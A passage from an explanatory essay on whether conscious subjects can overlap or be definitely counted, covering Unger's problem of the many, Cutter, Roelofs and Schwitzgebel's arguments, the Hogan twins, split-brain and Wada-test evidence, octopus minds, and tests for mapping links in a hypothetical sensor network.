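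A theory needs a rule beyond coherence to choose among near-duplicates, because a coherent system will usually remain coherent without one sensor. Suppose a theory counts every grouping that contains a loop as conscious. Version 3 would then have 192 subjects, because C can form loops with A, with B or with both, and each of these three sets of nodes can be combined with any of the 64 combinations of sensors. If every member also had to belong to a loop, only three subjects would remain. But each of those three would still have many near-duplicates, since every node consists of an enormous number of atoms and would work just as well without one of them.

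### Clouds and chocolate

Philosophers call this the problem of the many. Peter Unger introduced it in 1980, and the usual example is a cloud. A cloud's droplets thin out gradually towards its edges, so many different collections of droplets could be the cloud. Swapping a droplet at the left edge of one such collection for a droplet just beyond its right edge gives another collection with the same number of droplets and just as good a claim to be a cloud. There are millions of these collections, so there seem to be either millions of clouds or none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, philosophers have not settled whether the solution should come from metaphysics, philosophy of language or logic.

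The number of clouds matters little, but Unger (2004), in *The Mental Problems of the Many*, argues that the problem is far more disturbing when it concerns experience. When someone eats chocolate, we can say that one body digests it or that billions of overlapping bodies do, and the difference is little more than wording. But if billions of overlapping brains each support someone who tastes the chocolate, there are billions of tasters in one chair, and each believes that nobody else is having exactly that experience. Likewise, when two people talk, billions of speakers would be addressing billions of listeners. Unger finds this absurd and suspects that the difference between tasting and digesting has to do with the privacy of experience.

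So far, we have only seen that the idea seems strange. The tasters would be wrong to think they were alone, but they couldn't discover this through introspection, as Blackmon argued about overlapping subjects in general. Anyone who objects to a theory because it implies this multitude needs a reason to think the multitude is impossible, or at least very unlikely.

### The multitude as an objection

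Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, uses the multitude to attack physicalism, here the view that physical facts fully account for experience. One version of the argument goes as follows:

1. There is exactly one conscious being where you are, and it is you.
2. You are not your brain minus one neuron.
3. If physicalism is true, your brain minus one neuron is conscious.
4. So physicalism is false.

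The third step resembles Mørch's argument that most theories imply overlap, and Trenton Merricks published a similar argument in 1998. Cutter adds a brain in a vat that is just like yours but lacks that neuron, and a computer supplies the missing signals. A physicalist should accept that this brain would be conscious. If consciousness is intrinsic, then the part of your brain that exactly duplicates it, which is everything except that neuron, is conscious too.

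The philosopher Theodore Sider has suggested a way to avoid counting many overlapping subjects. A house without one of its windows would still be a house if it stood alone, but nobody thinks that a house with twenty windows contains twenty slightly smaller houses, because the word "house" applies only to the largest suitable thing. If "conscious" works the same way, there is only one conscious being in your chair.

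Cutter accepts this for houses and tables but calls it a "wretched subterfuge" for consciousness. If you are in agony, your brain minus one neuron is in a state just like agony, and refusing to call it agony doesn't help that part of your brain. Tables are different because nothing can go well or badly for them. This seems right, so a rule for choosing among near-duplicates has to be more than a rule about words. The exclusion postulate meets this requirement because it denies that the smaller system has any experience, but it then faces Blackmon's objection about exact duplicates.

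Cutter thinks dualism does better. On a dualist view, a law of nature could link all the overlapping bodies in your chair to a single non-physical subject, or it could cause just one of them, chosen at random, to have the experience. Cutter defends the apparent arbitrariness of a random choice by noting that tiny causes often have large effects, as when one more straw breaks a camel's back. But he finds it absurd that the whole difference between agony and no experience could *consist in* a few atoms.

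This difference between the two views is real, but it gives dualism only a modest advantage. Cutter admits that other possible laws would produce many subjects, so dualism permits the expected number without predicting it. He also concedes that physicalists can probably avoid the conclusion that there are many subjects if they say that only living organisms have parts. On that view, a brain minus one neuron does not exist as an object. Neither does the corridor network, so the network claim would be false however the network was wired.

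Defenders of overlap reject the first step, that there is exactly one subject. Cutter supports it by appealing to common sense and to the moral trouble that extra subjects would cause. But people formed their common-sense views without considering near-duplicates, so those views may be a poor guide to how many subjects there are.

### Why you are not part of a whale

Builes and Hare, in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?* (2023), ask whether knowing which subject you are could by itself be evidence about how many subjects there are. They start with a prisoner who doesn't know whether he is in the West Prison or the East Prison. He thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the West Prison has 99 times as many prisoners as the East Prison, and a 50 per cent chance that they have the same number. He then learns that he is in the East Prison. He had a 1 per cent chance of being there if the numbers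 were unequal, and a 50 per cent chance if they were equal. So his confidence that they are unequal should fall from 1/2 to 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

The argument about subjects has the same form. A body with *n* smallest parts has 2ⁿ − 1 groupings of them, the formula that gave 511 for the corridor, so one extra part roughly doubles the total. One of the two philosophers is about 20 kilograms heavier than the other and, by their estimate, has at least 2 to the power of 2 × 10²⁷ times as many groupings. If a large share of such groupings are conscious, nearly all the conscious beings on Earth are parts of its largest whale. You are not part of that whale, so you should be almost certain that the theory is false. By the same reasoning, the whale should perhaps be confident that the theory is true.

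Neither Builes nor Hare thinks this refutes the theory. One holds that learning only *who you are* should never change your view of what the world contains. The other points out that, if the theory is true, all the subjects in one body are aware of exactly the same things. You can then sensibly ask only which body you are in, not which subject you are, and you should treat each body as equally likely. The second reply is attractive for near-duplicates, but it wouldn't apply to A and B, because their experiences would differ.

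### Accepting many minds

Roelofs (2024) argues in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* that many overlapping minds are no more of a problem than many overlapping clouds, and rejects all the metaphysical, phenomenological and moral reasons considered for treating minds differently. On this view, implying a multitude of subjects does not by itself make a theory false, though the theory may be false for other reasons.

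According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, Roelofs also accepts a multitude of subjects, holding that every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject in the minimal sense. The corridor would then have at least 511 subjects. Nine disconnected pieces of electronics would have as many, so the number doesn't depend on the wiring. The interesting question would be which subjects had rich or coherent experience.

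The multitude is less alarming if we count subjects the way we count everyday objects. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that in everyday life we count things that overlap almost completely as one. We say there is one mug on a table, for example, although the mug minus a speck of glaze is, strictly, a second object. Roelofs thinks we can count minds and experiences this way too. If the overlapping tasters also share a single stream of consciousness, as Roelofs's earlier work suggests, there is only one taste of chocolate, however many subjects have it.

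This works well for a brain that loses a single neuron, but less well for the corridor, where each sensor is a ninth of the network. If we remove the sensors one at a time, each step may seem small, but only three of the nine elements are left at the end. The loop of A and C and the loop of B and C share only one node, so nobody would count them as almost the same thing. Counting by near-identity therefore deals with stray atoms but doesn't tell us how many subjects the nodes and loops make up.

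Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism* (2025), raises a problem that arises even when overlapping people differ by only a few atoms. Suppose God tells you that he will soon destroy all the near-identical people in your chair except one, by removing the few particles that set the others apart. It seems you could sensibly worry that you are probably not the survivor. But some philosophers who accept overlapping thinkers, including Roelofs, hold that the thinkers share their thoughts, so "I" refers to all of them. Segal argues that your worry would then make little sense.

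Roelofs could reply that it really doesn't make sense, because the shared stream of consciousness would continue whichever person was left. This is a good answer if the near-duplicates share one stream, but not if each has its own. So this defence of the multitude requires that one experience can belong to more than one person.

### Fame in the brain

Everyone in this dispute so far has assumed that there is a definite number of subjects, whether one or billions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted this. He rejected the "myth of selves as brain-pearls" and compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees and can be limited to certain circles. On his "fame in the brain" view, a brain process is conscious to the extent that it influences other brain processes. A sharp pain in the toe affects what you say, how you plan and how you walk, while a flicker at the edge of your vision might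 affect only where you look.

*Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) illustrates the idea with a model of a million people. Each person has a number and a "temperature" between −10 and +10, and can track the temperatures of ten others. A person's fame is the number of people who track them, from 0 to 999,999. At most ten people can be known to everyone else at once, but any number can be known to some people and not others.

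Schwitzgebel then adds another million people and varies who can keep track of whom:

- If each million can keep track only of its own members, there are two subjects.
- If anyone can keep track of anyone, there is one.
- If everyone can keep track of 100,000 people in the middle, but the rest are visible only to their own side and the middle, there are arguably two subjects that overlap. One might taste a cookie and hear a bell while the other hears the same bell and sees an aeroplane. Nobody experiences the cookie together with the aeroplane.
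- If people can keep track of anyone whose number is within a million of their own, there is a different circle for almost every person.

Subjects are hardest to count in the last arrangement. If each circle is a subject, there are about two million of them. Schwitzgebel finds this odd because two neighbouring circles might differ only by one person who never becomes famous, in which case the two subjects would always have the same experiences. It would also be surprisingly easy to create subjects, since this arrangement has only about one and a half times as many possible links as the one with two subjects. And real mental processes may be more like eddies in a stream than separate items like numbered people, so even "two million" would be an approximation. He concludes that no simple number describes this case.

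Most workspace theorists expect few such cases in human brains. They think a signal either has limited effects or "ignites" and spreads across the whole brain. If they are right, this could explain why human subjects are usually easy to count, but a machine could work differently.

### Between one mind and 201

In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) describe a machine whose minds are harder to count. The machine, which they call an ancillary mind after Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, consists of a computer orbiting a planet and 200 humanoid robots on the surface, all in constant contact. They assume that computers can be conscious and that the number of minds depends on how the parts process and exchange information.

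| Where the processing happens | What the signals are like | Number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| In the computer | Raw pictures and sound from the robots | 1 |
| In the robots | The computer only relays messages | 200 |
| In both | Thin, so each receiver must interpret them | 201 |
| In both | So fast and rich that location hardly matters | 1 |
| In both | Somewhere in between | No definite number |

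An "in between" case might involve twenty robots looking at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. The computer could adopt the majority's figure or the average, which is 54 per cent. It then sends its figure back, and the four robots could accept it or compromise. Decisions can work similarly. If a robot plans to pick one flower with strength 3.4 and the computer tells it to pick another with strength 2.6, the robot follows the stronger plan, wherever it came from. When the computer checks what a robot believes about the flowers, this may not clearly be either one mind examining itself or two minds talking.

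Version 3 of the corridor network has the same layout on a smaller scale, with C as the computer and A and B as the robots. The main argument against a definite number of subjects is the same as in version 2, where traffic between A and B grows, except that here engineers would join 201 minds, one connection at a time.

One particular connection could change the number of minds, just as water freezes at a particular temperature. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that we have no reason to expect the way the machine works to change suddenly in every such case, let alone at exactly the point where the number of minds should change. Someone could instead say that the number changes suddenly even though the machine works almost as before. Then 201 minds could become one without any of them noticing, which would separate consciousness from psychology in a strange way. Integrated information theory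 has this consequence, because its calculation always gives a whole number of subjects.

They add another puzzle. Suppose the robots do most of their thinking in a shared box, which gives each of them 999,999 experiences, and each robot also has one faint experience of its own. A switch turns off only these private experiences. If the robots then become one mind, someone flipping the switch could turn 200 minds into one and back again while hardly changing what anyone experiences. If they remain 200 minds, nothing in their experiences tells them apart.

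The sudden change from 200 to one is less mysterious than this suggests. In their 2025 paper, Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are exactly two sets, although they overlap. If we remove the 1 and the 4, only one set is left, {2, 3}. Subjects could be counted in the same way, as overlapping sets of experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson still resist counting them this way. They imagine a creature with a million experiences that are all unified, plus experiences of a green dot and a red dot that are each unified with everything except each other. By the strict count the creature is two subjects, although it would behave and think almost exactly like one.

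Much of this disagreement is about the word "subject". Once we know which experiences are unified with which, we know everything about the creature's experience, and the only question left is whether to call it one subject or two. But this way of counting works only if any two experiences are either unified or not. If unity comes in degrees, there may be no definite sets of unified experiences to count.

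### Can there be half a subject?

Many philosophers think that being a subject can't be a matter of degree. As Segal puts it, even a very dim light is a light. Someone who feels woozy still definitely feels something. Segal also argues that words with borderline cases normally allow comparisons. For example, some men are borderline cases of baldness, and one man can be balder than another. But there can't be *more* of a "something it is like" for one creature than for another, so there should be no borderline cases of experience.

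Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate the objection by asking us to imagine Marcel, who tastes a cake, feels the warmth of his tea and remembers his childhood. If we take away the taste and then the warmth, he is still a complete subject with fewer experiences. If we make the memory fainter, he still has a faint memory, and once it is gone there is no subject left. "A half-something is already a something, unless it is nothing," they write, so we never seem to reach a stage at which Marcel is half a subject.

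They reply that the test is unfair because it requires us to imagine exactly what it is like to be a borderline subject, which has no definite experience. Partly unified experiences raise a similar difficulty. When we try to imagine Marcel's experiences of taste and warmth as only partly unified, we bring both into our own imagination, which unifies them. A creature whose brain was spread among loosely connected tentacles might be able to imagine such a state in an equally disunified way.

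This is a good reply to the argument from imagination, but it doesn't show that borderline subjects are possible. The case for them still rests on the gradual changes in brains and machines. The reply also doesn't address Segal's point about comparisons, which doesn't depend on what we can imagine. Schwitzgebel and Nelson could answer that Segal's point concerns our present concept of consciousness, which they think may need revising.

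Segal's argument is also about the step from no subjects to one, which is different from the step from one to two. Every experience in a system could be definitely present even if some were only partly unified. So if A and B in version 2 exchanged more and more signals, there might always be a definite answer to whether each had an experience, but not to whether they were one subject or two.

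## Brains that share inputs or parts

A few people have brains with unusual connections, either from birth or because of surgery or illness, and some animals have naturally divided nervous systems. These cases show what happens to perception, speech and action when parts of a brain start or stop sharing signals, but they can't show directly who is having an experience. Nobody has joined two people's brains one fibre at a time to see when two subjects become one.

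### The Hogan twins

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in October 2006, are probably the closest natural case to two nodes that read the same sensors. They are conjoined at the head, and a thin band of neural tissue connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from every sense except smell and does some early processing.

*A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) describes what the twins can do. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what both of Krista's eyes see, while Krista can do this for only one of Tatiana's eyes. Krista dislikes ketchup and tries to stop Tatiana from eating it, apparently because she can taste it too. Each girl can tell when and where someone touches the other, which their mother says they find easier than seeing through the other's eyes. Tatiana can also move Krista's right arm, and Krista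 can move Tatiana's left leg.

Krista and Tatiana don't always react in the same way. In one documentary, Krista says her sister has a headache, and a moment later both girls howl at exactly the same time. Both also cried when Tatiana hurt herself in a sledging accident, but Krista said afterwards that she had felt it and that it hadn't hurt her.

When Cochrane wrote, no academic journal had published a thorough first-hand study of the twins. The evidence came from newspaper articles and television documentaries, which tend to select the most striking moments. Some of the claims would be easy to check. For example, the twins say they talk to each other in their heads, and Cochrane suggests testing this by asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud together.

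Cochrane thinks it very likely that the twins are two subjects. They have different preferences and sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. He gives more weight to the limbs that only one of them can move, because each girl presumably has a feeling of control that her sister lacks. It is harder to tell whether the two subjects share any experiences.

### One experience or two copies?

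Suppose someone strokes Krista's cheek and both girls feel it. They might share a single token experience, or Tatiana might have her own copy, as Mørch suggests. Cochrane describes two ways a copy could arise. The signal could split at Krista's thalamus before anyone is conscious of it, with one branch going to each girl's cortex. Or Krista could feel the touch first, and her experience could cause a similar one in Tatiana.

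The present evidence fits both sharing and copying. If the girls' descriptions matched perfectly, the copies might just be very good. If the girls reacted differently, they could still be sharing a sensation that one of them liked or noticed more. Brain scans might not settle the question, because although activity clearly out of step in the two brains would suggest copies, activity in step could be either one circuit or two similar processes. Even if both girls reported seeing movement while only one girl's motion area was active, that area might contribute to two separate experiences.

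In principle, a researcher could try to change how the sensation felt to one girl without changing how it felt to the other. The girls would have separate experiences if this were possible and a shared one if it were not. But the experiment would require much finer control over the brain than anyone has, and Cochrane notes that it would be far too invasive.

He therefore relies on a general principle about where conscious content occurs in the brain:

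1. The brain has no single place where everything comes together and becomes conscious.
2. Each aspect of an experience occurs where the brain processes that aspect. The brain doesn't usually make further copies of it elsewhere.
3. Some important processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before signals reach it. When Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's arm, she depends on such processing in Krista's brain.
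4. So when both girls feel the pain, at least some of what they feel is one experience that belongs to both.

Cochrane supports the second step by pointing out that repeated copying would be wasteful, and that damaging or stimulating particular sites can remove or produce particular aspects of experience. The girls' pains could still differ in other ways, for example if each brain located the injury separately.

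Cochrane also responds to Basile's worry that context changes every experience. If both twins hear the note D, but one hears it with an F sharp and the other with an F natural, the two chords sound different, yet the D makes a recognisable contribution to both. He accepts that a shared experience can't have conflicting qualities, so anything that changes the D itself would have to affect both girls.

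The main difficulty is that, on many theories, activity in the thalamus becomes conscious only when it interacts with other parts of the brain, and each twin has her own set of those parts. Cochrane replies that these interactions may make the content conscious without containing it. They seem to consist of synchrony or simple stimulation, which couldn't carry all the detail of a pain. He admits that if consciousness consists entirely in making information available across a whole brain, the twins can't share any.

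This reply makes sharing possible, but not as likely as Cochrane thinks. The twins could use one piece of neural content in two separate experiences, just as two people can each read the same page at once. To tell whether they share an experience, we would need to know whether it happens in the thalamus or whether the thalamus only supplies what each brain needs for its own experience.

### When surgeons separate the hemispheres

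Some people with severe epilepsy have a callosotomy, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. Researchers can therefore show something to one hemisphere and ask for a response that depends on the other.

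*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic result in which the word "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but when asked to draw with the left hand, draws a fire. The patient never reports a hot dog, although each hemisphere has processed its own word correctly.

Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, found a less complete division in two patients. As in the classic result, neither could compare objects on opposite sides of the visual field. But both could respond to things on either side using the left hand, the right hand or speech. Pinto, de Haan and Lamme (2017), in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, interpret the condition as one conscious agent with divided perception.

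Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) defend a different explanation, called cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere gets information from bodily movements the other causes. For example, if the right hemisphere moved the eyes towards an object, the left could use the feeling of that movement to locate the object. The patient would then answer correctly without the hemispheres forming a single agent.

Bekir and colleagues' new results support the classic view. They tested three patients with a complete callosotomy and one, BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of the corpus callosum intact at the back. In one test, a researcher touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. The table gives the number of correct answers.

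| Patient | Corpus callosum | Same hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ also said she felt nothing when a researcher put an object in her left hand, although that hand could locate touches well. The obvious explanation is that her right hemisphere registered the touch but her left hemisphere, which controls her speech, had no access to it.

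Most of the other tests were very short, and NR's results were mixed. He named three of five objects in his left hand, where guessing would give about one. The researchers still classed this as chance performance because it narrowly missed statistical significance. He also followed spoken instructions almost as well with his left hand as with his right. So even a complete callosotomy may not divide everyone's abilities the same way.

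The argument continued in abstracts for *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium scheduled for March 2026. Edward de Haan reported that patients' answers didn't depend on which hand they used, or whether they spoke, even when they were highly confident. Michael Miller, one of Bekir's co-authors, reported that some of the newer patients showed no sign of unified control when they did a version of Pinto's task while their eyes were tracked, but his abstract gives no figures. The two groups studied different patients, so both could be right about their own.

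### What a centimetre of fibres can do

The surviving fibres in BT's brain belong to a region that researchers usually associate with vision. Bekir and colleagues expected him to combine what he saw on the two sides but to have trouble with touch and language. Instead, he showed no sign of division on any test.

Researchers tested BT about six years after his operation. Some patients with similar remnants had specific difficulties when tested within a few months of surgery, so his brain may have learned to use the remaining fibres in new ways. But nobody tested BT soon after surgery, and it isn't clear what kind of information these fibres now carry. They might carry something more abstract than raw sensory signals, such as the idea of a spoon rather than the feel of one.

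Using brain scans, Santander and colleagues (2025) found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that such a remnant can keep activity in the two hemispheres integrated. A university press release by Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, had the subtitle "Even minimal fiber connections can unify consciousness", which goes further than the evidence. The scans measured brain activity, and the bedside tests measured what BT could do with information. Together they support access unity, but they don't establish that he has all his experiences together.

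Similar activity in both hemispheres also doesn't prove that they are connected. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that the main visual and auditory areas were active on both sides in all the callosotomy patients studied. Some connection between these areas may remain, but two hemispheres that hear the same sounds would show some similar activity even without a connection, just as A's and B's counts are correlated in version 1.

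The neuroscientist Christof Koch interprets BT's case through integrated information theory. In his abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, he argues that as a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, cutting a few more fibres must at some point turn one mind into two. This would happen when the whole cortex's Φ fell below that of one of the hemispheres, because under the exclusion postulate the whole would then no longer be the conscious system. BT would still have one mind, and the patients with a complete callosotomy would have two.

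This fits the results, but it isn't a strong test of the theory. The results compare patients who have about a centimetre of fibres with patients who have none, so they can't show whether the number of minds changes suddenly somewhere in between. Nobody measured Φ in these patients either. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the brain may need a minimum number of fibres to reorganise itself, which could sharply change what patients can do even if the number of minds doesn't change sharply.

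### One subject, two, or two that overlap

The philosopher Tim Bayne thinks a split-brain patient is still one subject, since the hemispheres remain connected below the cortex. On his view, the patient experiences "hot" and "dog" together but can't report or reason about them together. Pinto's results make Bayne's view more plausible, though a system with divided experience could also control its body in a unified way.

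Elizabeth Schechter has given the most detailed defence of the view that a split-brain patient has two subjects of experience. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) explain in *Counting subjects* that her argument starts with people who are still conscious after losing an entire hemisphere. A split-brain patient's body without the left hemisphere, or without the right, is like the body of such a person. If exact physical duplicates are alike in consciousness, each of these systems has what it needs for experience.

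The same is true of anyone with two hemispheres, so this doesn't yet show that split-brain patients have two subjects. Schechter also has to show that the hemispheres' experiences are not had together, and her evidence is that patients can't use both sets of information together. But as we saw with Mary at the red light, access unity and phenomenal unity are different, and Bayne denies that a failure of one implies a failure of the other.

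Schechter defines each of the two systems in a split-brain patient as the whole person minus one hemisphere, so the systems share the rest of the body, including the lower parts of the brain. If she is right, split-brain patients contain two overlapping conscious systems, whether or not those systems share an experience.

In the blog post *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter argues that two subjects in a split-brain patient might not notice each other, because both receive signals from the same body and both move it, so neither has the usual way of telling itself apart from someone else. When the left hand does something unexpected, the patient may say "I must have done it unconsciously". People with addictions also often act against their own intentions, and they don't conclude that somebody else is in control. Schechter infers that a split-brain patient is two thinkers but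 only one person, because the thinkers can't relate to each other as separate people. Two thinkers could behave this way, but we would expect the same behaviour if there were only one.

A third reading is that the patient's experiences are partly unified, like A and B's experiences of the left, middle and right of the corridor. If the patient feels anxious while seeing the two words, they could experience the anxiety together with each word without experiencing the two words together. This would explain why patients seem divided in recognising objects but not in their emotions. However, Cochrane points out that defenders of two subjects can say each subject has its own copy of the anxiety, so this reading faces the same problem as sharing between the Hogan twins.

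### The Wada test and stroke

All four of Bekir and colleagues' patients had a Wada test before surgery to find out which hemisphere controlled speech. In this test, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere and later the other while the patient tries to answer questions. Blackmon quotes a patient who described the test on an epilepsy forum. The patient noticed nothing different during the test of the right side, but "had no words" during the test of the left side, when every word seemed to be on the tip of the tongue.

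Strokes can have similar effects. During a stroke, the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor tried to find her doctor's business card so she could call for help. She could picture the card but could no longer tell writing from the background, and she was dismayed to realise how much she had lost.

Blackmon uses these reports to argue that a conscious brain contains smaller conscious systems:

1. To notice that you have lost an ability, you must have experienced having it.
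2. The part of the brain that notices the loss is a part that still works.
3. So that part was already conscious before the loss.
4. At that time, it was also part of a larger conscious system.
5. So one conscious system contained another.

The Wada test anesthetizes one hemisphere at a time, and a different part of the brain remains conscious each time, so the brain would already have contained at least two smaller conscious systems as well as the larger one. Many other regions could presumably remain conscious without the rest, and Blackmon accepts that the argument therefore implies an enormous number of overlapping conscious subjects.

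The rival view is that consciousness moves to whatever part of the brain is still working. It shrinks into the right hemisphere when the left is anaesthetised, spreads across the brain again as the anaesthetic wears off, and shrinks into the left when the right is anaesthetised. Neither hemisphere needs to have been conscious in its own right beforehand. Tononi accepts that the system behind a person's consciousness can move around the cortex in this way.

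Blackmon replies that if the right hemisphere wasn't conscious before, its apparent memories of being able to speak are either false or memories of what it was like to be a different conscious thing, the whole brain. Blackmon also points to magnetic pulses, which can disable a patch of cortex for a few milliseconds, an effect people sometimes notice. The rival view implies that a new conscious system appears and disappears in that time.

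These replies have some force against anyone who identifies each subject with a particular region of the brain. But if the subject is the person, the memory is true, because the same person could speak earlier and now can't. Similarly, if half the people at a meeting leave, the others can continue the meeting and remember what everyone said, but it doesn't follow that they were already holding a smaller meeting of their own before the others left.

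Blackmon also says the reports confirm a prediction, since if the surviving part had not been conscious before, we might expect it to behave as if it had just woken up with no memories. But it could have stored memories while it was helping to support the whole brain's consciousness, in which case the rival view predicts the same reports. The patient on the forum also wrote about the test afterwards, when both hemispheres were working again. These cases show that people can notice the loss of a large part of their brain's abilities, but they don't show that the remaining part had separate experiences before the loss.

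### The octopus

An octopus's nervous system seems to divide its work even more than a split-brain patient's does. The arms process much of their own sensory information and control many of their own movements, with relatively few connections to the central brain. In experiments published in 1963, amputated arms still grasped things that touched their suckers and moved away from a pinprick. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested at least considering whether an octopus has several selves, one for its brain and one for each arm. He also thinks an octopus might sometimes be two subjects that share a single pain.

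For Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that was comparing the welfare of different species, Gottlieb examined the idea that an octopus is nine subjects. He found some evidence that the arms have minds in a weak sense, but none that they are conscious. Schechter's argument doesn't help, because it depends on knowing that a person with one hemisphere is conscious, and we don't know that an arm is. Gottlieb and Fischer suggest asking instead whether an arm has a mind and then whether any of its mental states are conscious, but the answers would depend on disputed theories of mind and consciousness.

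An octopus arm's reaction to a pinprick is weak evidence that the arm feels anything. People with a complete spinal cord injury may pull a leg away from something harmful even though they can't feel it. The evidence that the whole animal feels pain is better. In a 2021 study of pygmy octopuses, Robyn Crook injected acid under the skin, and the animals groomed the spot until she gave them a local anaesthetic. They also came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic. But Crook concluded that the central brain processes this kind of signal, so an octopus might feel pain in an arm without the arm feeling anything.

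Gottlieb gives a probability of up to 0.1 that there are several subjects in split-brain cases, but no more than 0.025 that an octopus normally contains nine subjects. He raises the octopus figure to 0.035 for unusual situations, such as when the arms have been amputated or the brain isn't controlling them.

These numbers are one researcher's judgement and depend partly on his starting assumption that each animal is one subject unless there is good evidence of more. Under that assumption, a lack of evidence about the arms counts in favour of one subject. Someone who started without it could agree with him about every experiment and reach a higher figure. His figures for octopuses also concern subjects that can feel good or bad, so they aren't direct estimates of how likely an arm is to have experiences that feel neither good nor bad.

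## How to assess a claim about a particular network

Like Gottlieb's figures for octopuses, any assessment of a sensor network will depend partly on starting assumptions, but we can keep them separate from the facts about the wiring by working in this order:

1. State whether the claim is the node claim, the network claim or the sharing claim.
2. Map the causal links, by changing elements as well as watching them.
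3. List the groups of elements that could be a conscious system, and say where each one ends.
4. Apply each theory of consciousness to each of these candidates.
5. Weigh the theories against one another, and give the answer as a degree of confidence.

Engineers can usually complete the map for a machine, whereas the later steps involve disputed theories. A mistake in the map affects every later step, and an easy one to make is assuming that two nodes must be in contact because they agree.

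### Why agreement proves little

Suppose A and B each copy the same random bit from s3, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their outputs always match. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one thing by observing another, and here it is 1 bit, the most that two on-off devices can share. But A and B have no influence on each other, so destroying A would not change what B does.

Real devices make errors. If A and B each miscopy the bit 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82 per cent of the time. The information they share is then

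*I* = 1 + 0.82 × log₂ 0.82 + 0.18 × log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.32 bits

We would get the same figures if B never read s3 and instead received A's output through a faulty wire that flipped 18 per cent of the signals. So we can't tell which arrangement we have just by comparing the two outputs.

Although causes come before their effects, timing alone doesn't show that A affects B. If the signal from s3 takes one step longer to reach B than to reach A, A's output will predict B's next output without affecting it, much as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

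### Setting a node by hand

An engineer can tell these arrangements apart by setting A's output with a coin toss and watching B. In version 1, A and B then agree only half the time, and the information they share falls to zero. In version 2, B responds to whatever the engineer makes A send. The table shows what the engineer should see in each version while holding the sensors steady.

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
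|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, watch B | No change | B changes | B changes, after a detour through C |
| Set A, hold C fixed, watch B | No change | B changes | No change |
| Set C, watch A and B | No change | No change | Both change |

One negative result doesn't rule out a link. If B in version 2 used A's signal only when s3 was on, a test in an empty corridor would miss it. Six sensors have just 64 patterns of activity, so an engineer could try them all, but nobody could do the same for a brain.

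Setting A's output is also safer than unplugging A. If A and B shared a power supply, unplugging A might disturb B even in version 1, and the engineer would then record a link that carries no signal.

### Where a system ends

A complete map of the links still doesn't tell us which group of elements to assess. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, argue that this boundary problem affects every theory that ties consciousness to a system's computational structure. If a measure classes a system as conscious, it will tend to class three other kinds of thing as conscious too:

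- parts of the system, such as a brain without one of its lobes
- the system with something irrelevant attached
- collections of conscious systems, such as a crowd.

One can apply the measure to every possible group of elements and see where it peaks. A single peak across an ordinary brain would suggest one mind, and two peaks in a split brain would suggest two. Fekete and colleagues think this could be useful but find it ad hoc, because we have no independent way to check the measure in unfamiliar cases.

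They require instead that the boundary follow from how the system itself works, not from how an observer chooses to describe it. They call a property "systemic" if it meets two conditions. First, however we divide the system in two, the property of the whole must differ from what the two pieces have when they run separately. Second, the system must not itself be a piece of this kind in something larger.

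We can try this on the corridor with a deliberately simple measure, the number of two-way links inside a group. In version 3, the three nodes together score 2, because C has two-way links with both A and B. Any way of dividing the three nodes loses at least one of these links. Adding the sensors leaves the score at 2, because they only send signals. The group of three nodes therefore has a definite border. A and C alone don't qualify, because they are part of this larger group. The same test selects A and B in version 2 and nothing in version 1.

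Anyone who counted the links would find the same borders, but someone had to decide to count only two-way links. If we also counted one-way links, version 1 would have ten of them, and the border would include all six sensors and three nodes. It would also have to include anything else that sends the network a signal. So the demand rules out some measures, but we still need a theory to explain why two-way links should matter for experience.

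Fekete and colleagues also show how hard it is to divide a system fairly. They ask whether a swarm of bees could have a collective mind. If each bee's brain follows the same rules whether or not other bees are around, the other bees are just input, and a collective mind would explain nothing further. If the presence of the swarm changes the rules that each brain follows, a collective mind is at least possible. To find out, we would need to replace half the bees with something like holograms of recorded dances, which provide the same signals but never respond. If we only removed those bees, the rest would lose their normal surroundings. In version 2, the engineer could similarly replace A with a recording of A's past signals.

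Sometimes there is no suitable replacement. Doctors might learn whether the cerebellum contributes to experience by temporarily switching it off, but if they did the same to the brain stem, the patient would lose consciousness, and we still wouldn't know whether the brain stem was part of the conscious system or only kept that system running.

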